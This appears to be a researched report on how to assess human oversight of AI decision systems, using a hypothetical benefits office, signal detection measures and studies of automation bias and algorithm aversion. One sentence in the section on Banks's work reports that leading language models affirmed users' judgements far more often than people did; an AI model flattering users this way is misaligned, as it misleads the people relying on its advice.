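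Each answer records documentation and implementation separately, so the questionnaire can capture a rule that nobody follows yet or a sound practice that nobody has written down, which a single checkbox could not. But the organisation itself judges whether it has implemented a measure, and no answer records whether the measure works, so an override button that caseworkers never dare to press would still count as documented and implemented.

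The Spanish material has been used more in practice than the other instruments. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the guides came out of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies worked on 12 high-risk systems in six sectors, including employment, essential services and healthcare products. The companies went through simulated conformity assessments, which covered human oversight, error rates and demographic bias, among other things.

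It is less clear what the trial proved. The announcement describes sandboxes in general as places to test systems under real conditions, but the manual calls the Spanish one a "theoretical testing environment". The manual states that the checklists were tested successfully but gives no figures and does not define success. The sandbox is good evidence that companies can complete the questionnaires, but not that companies with better answers have overseers who catch more errors.

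The guides are not binding. AESIA wrote them to provide help until harmonised standards became available, and planned to revise them once the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that affects the AI Act.

### Oversight as one control among many

Oversight also appears in general lists of AI controls. An early European example is the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-evaluation list by AI HLEG, an expert group that the European Commission set up. Human agency and oversight is the first of the list's seven requirements. The Digital Transformation Agency's AI standard for the Australian government requires teams to define "human oversight and control mechanisms" when they design a system. This is a document item, because a team can meet it with a definition.

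Oversight takes up little space in larger catalogues. The Secure Controls Framework's *Human-in-the-Loop & Escalation* (2026) is one of 1,534 controls. An organisation meets it by having mechanisms that require human review of high-risk or ambiguous AI actions, with clear escalation paths. The benefits office met it even when it caught no errors, because every claim needed a caseworker's signature and every override went to a supervisor. Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain human oversight over artificial intelligence systems* divides oversight into more specific supporting controls. These closely follow Article 14 and are mostly capacity items, such as measures that enable overseers to interrupt the system, interpret its output and stay aware of over-reliance.

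Saxton pays more attention to evidence in *AI Adoption Controls Framework*, a free, single-author framework with 93 controls in 11 domains, from strategy and data to culture and security. Each control comes with assessment questions, the evidence an assessor would expect, one accountable role and a description of five levels. For organisations that use AI agents, Saxton adds five criteria, including a person's approval for consequential actions and a way to stop each agent immediately.

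The framework assesses an organisation or a defined part of it, and Saxton states that it is not a test of a single AI system. Where an organisation uses AI in many places, the assessor examines a sample. If a city council had 30 AI systems and an assessor picked six at random, the benefits system would have a one-in-five chance of being included, so a good score for the council would provide little information about the caseworkers' oversight of that system.

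Saxton distinguishes practices that an organisation has documented and applied throughout from those it also measures and checks. Organisations normally aim only for the first, although separate controls cover the monitoring of live systems. An independent reviewer is sampling the framework's cross-references to standards and laws. This review can show whether the framework matches those texts, but not whether organisations that score well have effective overseers.

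Some publications with "oversight" and "framework" in their titles do not assess oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) helps an organisation choose a form of oversight. The organisation identifies how it will use the system, assesses the risk and selects a human role to match. That role is general supervision where the risk is low, and active involvement in decisions where it is medium or high. The method would probably put a caseworker in the loop at the benefits office, but the office already had one when all 50 errors went through.

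### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it assesses | Who answers | What counts as evidence | Kind of item | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | The oversight measures around one system | The EU institution that uses the system | A tick, with no proof specified | 13 document, 16 capacity, 12 result | None reported |
| Gaube and colleagues' template | The roles and processes for overseeing one system | Developers, deployers, auditors, regulators or researchers | Written descriptions | Mostly documents that describe capacities | Four cases, completed by co-authors |
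| AESIA guide and questionnaire | One high-risk system against Article 14 | Provider and deployer | 32 documents, and the organisation's own account of its progress | Mostly documents, some capacities, and a test whose results no listed document records | 12 systems in a sandbox, with no figures on results |
| Saxton's framework | An organisation or part of one | The organisation, with one accountable role for each control | Evidence specified for each control, with samples of AI uses | Documents and applied practice first, measurement at higher levels | Review of cross-references under way |

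The choice of instrument affects which faults an assessor finds. An office may give its caseworkers the records, time and authority they need, but still pay them a bonus for each extra claim they close. No item in the EDPS checklist concerns pay. The most helpful item would be the maximum workload for each shift, because a caseworker limited to 50 claims would gain nothing by rushing. Regularly planting errors could also show that caseworkers were missing wrong recommendations, but not why.

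The template by Gaube and colleagues would require the office to describe its overseers' goals and priorities. A caseworker might mention the bonus, but a manager completing the form would more likely write "accurate decisions". AESIA's forced-error test could make the office look better than it is. Because the test takes place outside live service, a caseworker has no bonus to lose by reading the file, so she might catch every planted error but still approve real claims after a glance.

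## Which bodies and roles are assessed

The caseworkers in the benefits office did not introduce the bonus for closing extra claims, and they cannot abolish it. An assessor who questions only caseworkers may discover hasty approvals but will learn little about the managers whose pay rules encourage them. Frameworks differ in whom they question. The EDPS checklist deals mainly with the people who use or supervise a system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), begins with the board and senior management, and offers financial firms 12 practices as options to choose from rather than as a standard.

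### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight: people follow individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they cause harm.
- Systemic oversight: people study the system over many cases and can recalibrate, retrain or redesign it, or change the work around it.
- Compliance oversight: people enforce legal and contractual obligations, for example by ordering developers to retrain a hospital's system after reports from patients.

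In the head-scan software example, a radiologist corrects individual results. A clinical safety officer follows trends across many scans and considers effects such as unnecessary or missed treatment. A governance committee can limit the software to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the supplier.

People in one layer often cannot see problems that are obvious in another. Suppose that 30 of the benefits system's 50 daily errors concern seasonal workers. Each of the 20 caseworkers sees only one or two of these errors a day, so they look like isolated mistakes. An analyst who examines all 1,000 claims would see all 30 and could have the system repaired. But the analysis comes too late for the claimants the office refused that morning, whom only a caseworker could have helped.

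The layers describe roles, and one person can have several. The radiologist uses the software, oversees its individual results and reports suspicious patterns to colleagues in the systemic layer. In a small organisation, one manager might do the work of all three layers. An assessor should then ask who reviews that manager's decisions.

### What an assessor can ask each role

Assessors can fairly ask people about what they are able to know and change. A caseworker can explain how she checked a claim, but not why the office bought the system. The board accepted the system's risks and can explain that decision, but it would not know whether a particular claimant does seasonal work.

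| Role | What an assessor can fairly ask | Evidence worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline overseers | Can you see the evidence, judge the recommendation and change it in the time you have? | Observation at the desk, logs of which records they opened, test results |
| System owners and developers | What do you do when overseers report a fault? | Records that link a reported fault to a repair, with dates |
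| Risk and compliance staff | Have you checked the owner's account yourselves, and can you restrict the system? | Their own analyses, and objections that changed a decision |
| AI committee | What do you decide, and on what information? | Minutes that show refusals, conditions and follow-up |
| Internal audit | Have you examined whether oversight works, or only whether a policy exists? | Case files the auditors examined, findings, and later checks on repairs |
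| Senior management | Do staffing, targets and pay leave room for careful review? | Budgets, workload figures, bonus rules, and responses to bad results |
| Board | What limits have you set, and how would you learn that oversight was failing? | A statement of acceptable risk, board papers, and minutes of questions asked |

Assessors should ask people in more than one role about the same matter, such as the right to stop the system. The EDPS wants operators to have formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a general fault. A manager can show that the rule exists, but only caseworkers can say whether they would dare to use it. The most useful evidence is how the organisation treated the last person who stopped the system.

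Many organisations buy their software, so the owner of a system may be unable to repair it. The FSB reports that financial firms often know little about how a supplier built a system, yet they remain accountable for its results. It advises them to check before buying how far the design allows human oversight. The benefits office should be able to show a contract that obliges its supplier to correct faults, because without one its system owner can do little more than forward complaints.

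Some large banks keep a central inventory that records each AI system's purpose, risks, approvals and responsible staff, while others with fewer systems use spreadsheets. An assessor can test either kind by calling the person listed as responsible for a system and asking about its last failure.

Committees need similar scrutiny, because they can meet every month without ever refusing anything. Their independence matters too. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive. The group chooses AI projects, coordinates their introduction, and also ensures that the bank applies its risk and compliance standards consistently. The FSB presents this as a success, but an assessor should still ask who can overrule the group when it wants to introduce a system that conflicts with those standards.

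### The three-lines model

Many financial firms separate these duties into three "lines of defence". In the FSB's version, the first line is the business unit that uses the system and assesses its results, risks and controls. The second line consists of risk and compliance functions, which keep an overview of AI risks across the organisation and may assess them independently. The third line, usually internal audit, provides independent assurance. How formally a firm applies this structure depends on its size and complexity.

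The three lines group people by their distance from the business unit that benefits from the system, whereas the three layers of Gaube and colleagues group them by what they monitor and can change. The caseworker and the analyst work in different layers, but both belong to the first line if they report to the head of benefits. That manager could discourage both of them from reporting bad news. For this reason, the FSB considers it essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from development, and that the staff involved have enough skill and power to challenge what they find.

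Separate lines may still rely on the same evidence. The first line in the benefits office could report that caseworkers reviewed 100% of recommendations, because every claim has a signature. Risk staff could confirm the percentage from the same signatures, and auditors could confirm that risk staff followed their procedure. Each line would have accurately reported what it checked, even though all 50 errors reached claimants. To prevent this, someone outside the first line has to compare the decisions in a sample of claims with the income records.

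### What the board should know

The FSB expects the board and senior management to set limits on the use of AI, pay for the necessary skills and technology, and review their approach regularly. The limits can include bans on certain uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on the governance of AI, also addresses governing bodies, including those outside finance.

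A board depends on the reports it receives. The FSB's examples of these include risk reports, audit reports, and accounts of failures and how the firm dealt with them, as well as measures of AI adoption such as time saved, use by staff and customer satisfaction. A board that saw only the adoption figures might think the benefits office was doing well even if caseworkers were approving claims at a glance, because that saves a great deal of time. The EDPS asks organisations to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions and to review the results with management. The benefits office's board should receive at least the number of wrong decisions that caseworkers failed to catch, and an explanation of how the office arrived at that number.

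An assessor can check whether directors use the information they receive. If board papers showed for six months that caseworkers had not overridden any recommendations, and the minutes record no question about it, the board was informed but did not exercise oversight. But it would be unreasonable to blame the board for a bad decision about one claimant.

### Accountability or a person in the loop

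*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than reviewing individual outputs. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the FSB. In that version, regulators call human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they had the technology.

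The argument is most persuasive for AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions by themselves. A person who approves each of an agent's thousands of steps is unlikely to understand many of them. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be necessary. Industry participants had raised the same difficulty at roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised.

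In its own report, the FSB still gives frontline staff a role in oversight. It states that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring. It also suggests that humans approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It says overseers should have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it advises firms to investigate staff who approve an AI agent's recommendations every time.

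There are good reasons to assess frontline staff even if accountability comes first. An accountable executive can answer for a wrongful refusal afterwards, but cannot prevent it without someone who reads the claim. The benefits system makes 3,000 wrong recommendations over 60 working days, and a director who signs a quarterly statement of responsibility does not correct any of them. The director also depends on frontline staff for information. If caseworkers approve every recommendation, the director's report will show complete agreement between staff and system, which looks like evidence that the system is excellent.

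It is also not always clear what accountability requires. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a financial firm. After a review of AI for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reported that this regime would stay unchanged but expected clarification on how it applies to autonomous AI. The FCA later published findings on good practice, but Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, found that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. An assessor who finds an executive's name in a policy should therefore ask what that executive must do and what would count as failing to do it.

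### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and blaming this person similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that organisations can scapegoat individual overseers.

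For example, when a wrongful refusal becomes public, the benefits office in its original state can point to the signature of a caseworker who had neither the records nor the authority to prevent it.

Past failures give an assessor the best evidence. Suppose the office wrote 12 incident reports last year, and 11 of them give "caseworker error" as the cause and recommend retraining. If the caseworker could not open the income records in nine of those 11 cases, training would not have helped her. For each failure, an assessor should establish:

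- what the person blamed could see and change at the time
- whether investigators also examined the choices of designers, suppliers and managers
- whether the organisation changed anything apart from that person's training or job
- how it treated staff who had refused to sign or had warned of the fault

The EDPS checklist partly addresses this by calling for systemic reviews instead of scapegoating, and for a root-cause analysis after each failure. But an office could follow this procedure and still name an inattentive caseworker as the root cause every time, so the assessor has to read the conclusions of these analyses.

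An overseer at any level is in a crumple zone if her blame is out of proportion to her control. The caseworker who had the records, the time and the authority but pursued the bonus is not in one. She bears some responsibility, although she shares it with the managers who offered the bonus. A senior manager might be in one if she is named as accountable for a purchased system that the supplier does not let her inspect and the chief executive does not let her switch off.

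### Relations between the people around a system

The assessments described so far examine one role at a time. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this approach is incomplete because oversight depends more on relations between people than on the relation between one person and a system. Banks draws on research into professional expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law, which found that experts develop and use their knowledge by interacting with others. If so, an organisation cannot train a caseworker in oversight once and expect her to apply the skill in any setting. Banks names three relations in particular: among the professionals who use a system, between these users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect.

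Banks expects AI to weaken the first of these relations. A precise-looking score can give a professional less reason to consult a colleague, and people who consult each other less may become less tolerant of criticism. Banks supports this with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did on average. The study is relevant to a caseworker who asks a chatbot for advice, but it offers little evidence about a system that only recommends granting or refusing a claim.

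Relations with developers matter because each side knows things the other doesn't. For example, caseworkers know how seasonal work appears in income records, and developers know which records the system uses. Banks therefore wants developers to study workplaces and users to help select data and monitor models. This seems to conflict with the FSB's advice that staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped design it. An organisation can follow both recommendations if caseworkers and developers repair the system together and someone else judges whether the repair worked.

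An assessor could examine these relations by asking caseworkers whom they last consulted about a difficult claim, and asking developers what fault a caseworker last reported to them. If a developer has never heard of a fault that caseworkers complain about every day, the organisation has a problem that training records would not show. Claimants can add what staff may not know, such as whether anyone explained a refusal or answered the telephone. These conversations are hard to score, and Banks offers a theory but no tested measure. They are best used to find problems that an assessor can then confirm in the files.

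### When two overseers rely on each other

Suppose the benefits office appoints a second reviewer for every claim, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of errors. If the caseworker and the second reviewer are both careful, and the errors that one misses are no harder for the other to find, 20 of the day's 50 errors get past the caseworker and eight get past both. But if each relies on the other and catches just 20%, 32 errors reach claimants, compared with 20 if a careful caseworker had worked alone.

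Interviewing each reviewer separately about training, time and authority would not reveal a problem, because both have what they need. The office's figures would not help much either. The EDPS asks organisations to record how often reviewers agree, but that rate would be the same whether both reviewers approved everything or both decided every case correctly.

An assessor should ask the caseworker and the second reviewer separately who compares the claimant's stated income with the records. If each names the other, nobody makes the comparison. The assessor can confirm this from the log of who opened the records, and should then address the finding to the manager who divided the work, since neither reviewer broke a rule.

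The reporting rules in the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues documented add to this risk. The technician and the compliance officer report problems to each other, so each could assume the other was dealing with a reported problem. The employer could prevent this by naming one of them to decide on every report by a deadline, and by setting a threshold for stopping the scoring.

In the benefits office, the manager could assign the income comparison to the caseworker and have the second reviewer decide each claim without seeing the caseworker's decision. At eight minutes a claim, this would take 20 more full-time reviewers. The EDPS asks for a second independent check only where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone, such as withdrawing funds. If the system recommends 200 refusals a day, a second check on those alone would take four more people. The claimants with the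 most to lose would then get two independent reviews, but catching wrongful awards would still depend on one caseworker.

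## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

An assessor may know that one named person in the benefits office compares every claimant's stated income with the records, but still not know how many of the day's 50 wrong recommendations that person catches. To find out, the assessor has to count both the wrong recommendations that caseworkers override and the correct ones they override by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise, offers a way to combine the two counts.

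### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers. The signal is an error in the system's output, and unfair outputs count as errors along with inaccurate ones.

Correct outputs can produce the same warning signs as wrong ones. A gap between two income figures, for example, may only mean that the claimant has changed jobs. The overseer therefore needs a threshold, which she may never have put into words, for how much evidence justifies an override. There are four possible results:

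| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. In the benefits office, the system gets 950 recommendations right and 50 wrong each day. A rise of one percentage point in the hit rate therefore means overseers catch one more error every two days on average, while the same rise in the false-alarm rate means they wrongly override nine or ten more correct recommendations every day.

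Langer, Baum and Schlicker distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. The distinction helps an assessor choose a remedy. For example, giving caseworkers access to income records should improve their sensitivity. Dropping a rule that a supervisor must approve each override would only make them more willing to override, so they would catch more errors but also override more correct recommendations.

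The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who overrides 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. If she overrides both at the same rate, her d′ is 0, whatever that rate is. The formula assumes that the evidence from wrong outputs and from correct outputs follows two bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their centres.

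### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose that two teams of caseworkers review the same 1,000 recommendations, and each team overrides 40 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 35 of 950 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.7% |
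| d′ | 0.25 + 2.31 = about 2.6 | −1.28 + 1.79 = about 0.5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45 + 35 = 80 |

Team A removes 20 of the system's 50 errors and team B adds 30, but a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the teams apart. An office that chose only "override frequency" from the sample indicators in the EDPS checklist would learn very little about whether its overseers catch errors.

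Team B did better than chance, since 40 random overrides would on average have left 86 wrong decisions. Its caseworkers have some ability to spot errors, but not enough for a task in which 19 in 20 recommendations are correct. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and only one in eight of team B's overrides is.

A high hit rate can also mislead. Suppose managers tell team A to override whenever it has the slightest doubt. Its sensitivity stays the same, but its hit rate rises to 80%. With a d′ of 2.6, its false-alarm rate rises to about 4.3%, which means it wrongly overrides 41 correct recommendations a day. The office would then make 51 wrong decisions a day, one more than the system would make alone. It might still accept this if most of the errors it caught were wrongful refusals and most of those it created were wrongful awards, but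 d′ does not measure how serious each kind of error is.

The formula fails for caseworkers who approve everything, because z has no finite value at a rate of zero. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of overrides and 1 to each total number of outputs. For the original benefits office, this gives a d′ of about 0.9, higher than team B's, even though nobody there overrode anything. An assessor should therefore ask for the four counts as well as d′.

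### What the 95% figure for VioGén leaves out

The EDPS cites *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, for the 95% agreement rate between Spanish police and VioGén. Eticas took this rate from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. Eticas writes in one place that 95% of scores were left unaltered and in another that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. These claims differ, since every officer might alter a few scores. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) supports the claim about scores.

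In addition, officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it, so they had to accept scores that overestimated the danger. The override rate therefore covers only scores that officers thought too low.

Suppose VioGén scores 1,000 cases, rates 100 of them too low, and officers raise 50 scores. If all 50 had been too low, the officers' hit rate is 50% and their false-alarm rate is zero. If none had been, their hit rate is zero and their false-alarm rate is 5.6%. In both cases they followed the tool 95% of the time.

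VioGén did make errors for officers to catch. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study in which VioGén's own developers measured its performance by the "area under the curve", where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that, given one woman who was later assaulted again and one who was not, the tool would rank them in the wrong order about 20% to 34% of the time.

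Of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or unspecified VioGén risk rating, according to a document El Mundo published that year. But official statistics in the Eticas audit put about 94% of active cases in 2015 in the lowest two categories, so the women who died had much the same ratings as everyone else. This is a reason to doubt that the ratings predicted killings, although 15 deaths are few and VioGén had no separate homicide scale until 2019. These figures do not show whether officers had evidence that should have made them raise the scores.

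Changes in behaviour are better evidence of automation bias. Eticas cites research from 2020 which found that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload does not make a tool more accurate, so the greater agreement suggests that officers were checking less.

To calculate a hit rate, researchers would need access to individual cases and an independent judgement of the risk in each. Later assaults are an imperfect guide to that risk, because a high score brings police protection, and effective protection makes the score look too high. Spain's interior ministry has not often given academics access to the data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The ministry refused Eticas an internal audit. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it then criticised Eticas's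 external audit for relying on 31 interviews when VioGén had made more than five million assessments. That criticism does not apply to the 95% figure, which did not come from the interviews.

The 95% figure is old. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported a revision of the system, which removed the "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detailed information about victims, according to Spain in English (2025). The figure therefore can't be assumed to describe how officers use the current version.

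### Planted errors

An office does not normally know which recommendations are wrong. To count every error the overseers missed in one day's work, someone would have to decide all 1,000 claims again, which would take 133 hours at eight minutes each. Planting errors in the recommendations takes less time because the office already knows the right answers.

Airport security uses a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images a screener is watching, at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to react in real time and immediately learns whether she found the threat. Missing it harms nobody because it isn't real. The EDPS recommends the technique partly to counter the loss of vigilance among people who oversee a system that rarely fails in an obvious way.

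The Spanish and EU guidance differ on whether an organisation may insert deliberate errors in live service. AESIA keeps its forced-error mode out of live service because it thinks deliberate errors could lead to real ones. The EDPS checklist calls for regular "anomaly injections" as long as they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

The benefits office could satisfy both concerns fairly well by inventing claimants. It would create a complete file for someone who qualifies for support, have the system recommend a refusal, and delete the claim after the caseworker had decided it. If the deletion failed, no real family would lose money. Changing the recommendation on a real claim would be riskier, because failing to correct it afterwards could leave someone without an income. Even if nothing goes wrong, 50 planted claims take one caseworker a full day.

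Planted errors give a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. To find the false-alarm rate, the office can have a specialist check every real override. For team A, that means checking 40 claims a day, which takes about five hours and 20 minutes. The two tests together can also be used to estimate how many errors the system makes. If the specialist confirms that 30 of the day's real overrides were right, and caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors, the system probably made about 50 errors that day, because 30 is 60% of 50.

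This estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose team A catches 18 of 20 ordinary errors but only 12 of the 30 that concern seasonal workers. Its hit rate on real errors is 60%, but the office would measure 90% if it planted only ordinary errors. The office can correct this by planting copies of errors the system has actually made, in the same proportions, though this leaves out any kind of error that nobody has noticed.

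### How many planted errors are enough

Chance also affects the result. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. An office that repeated the test many times and calculated the interval each time would include the true rate about 95% of the time. These intervals use Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions:

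| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

Fifty planted errors are enough for some purposes, such as checking whether team A's oversight reduces errors. If the team's hit rate is 46%, it would miss 27 of the 50 errors the system makes a day, and if it is 72%, it would miss 14. If the team also creates ten errors a day, the office makes between 24 and 37 wrong decisions a day. Even 37 is fewer than the 50 the system would make alone, so the assessor can conclude that the oversight helps.

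The same test is too small to show modest progress. If the team caught 35 of 50 errors the next time, the rise from 60% to 70% could easily be luck, and an assessor should not count it as an improvement when grading. The test is also far too small to judge individuals. Fifty errors spread over 20 caseworkers come to two or three each, so a caseworker who misses all of hers may be as good as a colleague who had better luck.

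The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the table shows. The calculation treats each planted error as an independent trial, but one tired caseworker may miss several in a row. It also does not account for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones.

Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat such tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt one. Both seem good reasons to retest. After an update, the system may make kinds of error that caseworkers have never seen, and the previous hit rate then measures how well they caught errors that no longer occur.

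### When staff know about the tests

A caseworker who knows she is being tested may behave differently in at least two ways. She may try harder, which makes her better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones while the test lasts. She may also expect more errors and override on weaker evidence, which raises both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. An assessor who records only the hit rate would mistake this greater readiness to override for greater skill.

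The expectation of errors is a particular problem in a separate test environment. In a training exercise, half of the claims might be wrong, compared with one in 20 in the office. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined it by giving breast radiologists one cancer for every healthy case, a far higher proportion than in normal screening. The radiologists read the images without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

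In live service, the office can tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when. If staff read every file more carefully because any claim might be a test, the tests improve real oversight, and the measured hit rate is accurate as long as the tests continue. The hit rate becomes misleading if the office plants errors only in the month before an audit.

Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Invented claimants might all have new account numbers, or a caseworker who spots a planted claim might warn her colleagues. To check for this, the office can have specialists reassess a sample of real claims without seeing the original decisions. If caseworkers catch 90% of planted errors but only about half of the real ones in the sample, either they can recognise the planted claims or the planted errors are too easy to spot.

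These effects will vary between workplaces, so an office that relies on planted errors should measure them itself. After agreeing with staff representatives that tests may take place, it could announce them to a randomly chosen half of its teams and run them unannounced in the others. The difference in real errors caught would show how much the announcement matters. Caseworkers who expect punishment for each missed planted error also have a reason to override anything doubtful, which could make team A perform like the team that catches 80% of errors but leaves the office with 51 wrong decisions.

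### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have also planted errors in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 *Radiology* study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

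| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results look even worse when corrections of wrong suggestions are compared with departures from right ones, as in signal detection. Inexperienced readers departed from 20.3% of right suggestions, which is about the same as the share of wrong ones they corrected. Very experienced readers corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7% of right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The comparison slightly understates how well all the readers noticed errors, because it counts rejecting a wrong suggestion but choosing another wrong category as a failure.

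The study is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but its percentages do not carry over to hospitals. The readers saw invented suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. In daily work, errors might be rarer and readers less alert to them, or long experience with a real tool might teach readers where it fails.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect overall. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients with depression and chose a treatment for each. Each clinician saw some cases with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and some without, and the recommendations came with different kinds of explanation. A choice was correct if it matched the treatment agreed on by a panel of expert psychopharmacologists.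 On average, recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices.

That average hides a case in which, according to the EDPS, accuracy fell significantly because a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. At the benefits office, a short reason such as "income above limit" is easy to add to a screen and can make a wrong refusal more convincing. An assessor who plants wrong recommendations should give them the same kind of explanation that real ones carry.

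### When people distrust good advice

The experiment with recruitment and lending professionals at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced the opposite problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, carried it out in three steps in 2023:

- They had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return money that someone had lent them.
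- They used the results to train systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" version did not.
- They asked 1,411 professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI system, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one.

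Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. But even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more than the professionals who had no system. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good, and found no automation bias in the usual sense.

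The system still influenced the participants. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic system favoured men, although Gaudeul and colleagues had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it, and the experiment supports both points.

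These professionals rejected almost half of the system's clearest recommendations, but they were mostly not correcting its mistakes. Their override rate alone would make them look like excellent overseers, so an assessor should be as cautious about a high override rate as about VioGén's low one.

The EDPS also takes from this study the finding that employees put their company's interests before fairness. The evidence for this is weaker than a reader might assume from the figure of 1,411, because it comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, who saw it as their role to represent their employer's point of view. The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. An organisation can act on both points even though they come from a small group.

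What counts as an error in the experiment also depends on the aim of the selection. The generic systems predicted applicants' results correctly about 91% or 92% of the time, and the fair ones 84.5%, though Gaudeul and colleagues did not check these figures on separate data. Overriding the generic system's preference for a man might have been a hit if the aim was fairness and a false alarm if the aim was to find the person who could add fastest. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore require researchers to choose a standard of fairness before measuring whether anyone detects unfairness.

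Choosing a standard for what counts as an error can be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) considers an overseer of a hiring system whose provider has defined fairness statistically. EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics and more on context and judges' intuition, so an output can meet the provider's definition and still be unlawful. If the right answer is unsettled, it is hard to show that an overseer accepted a wrong one because of automation bias.

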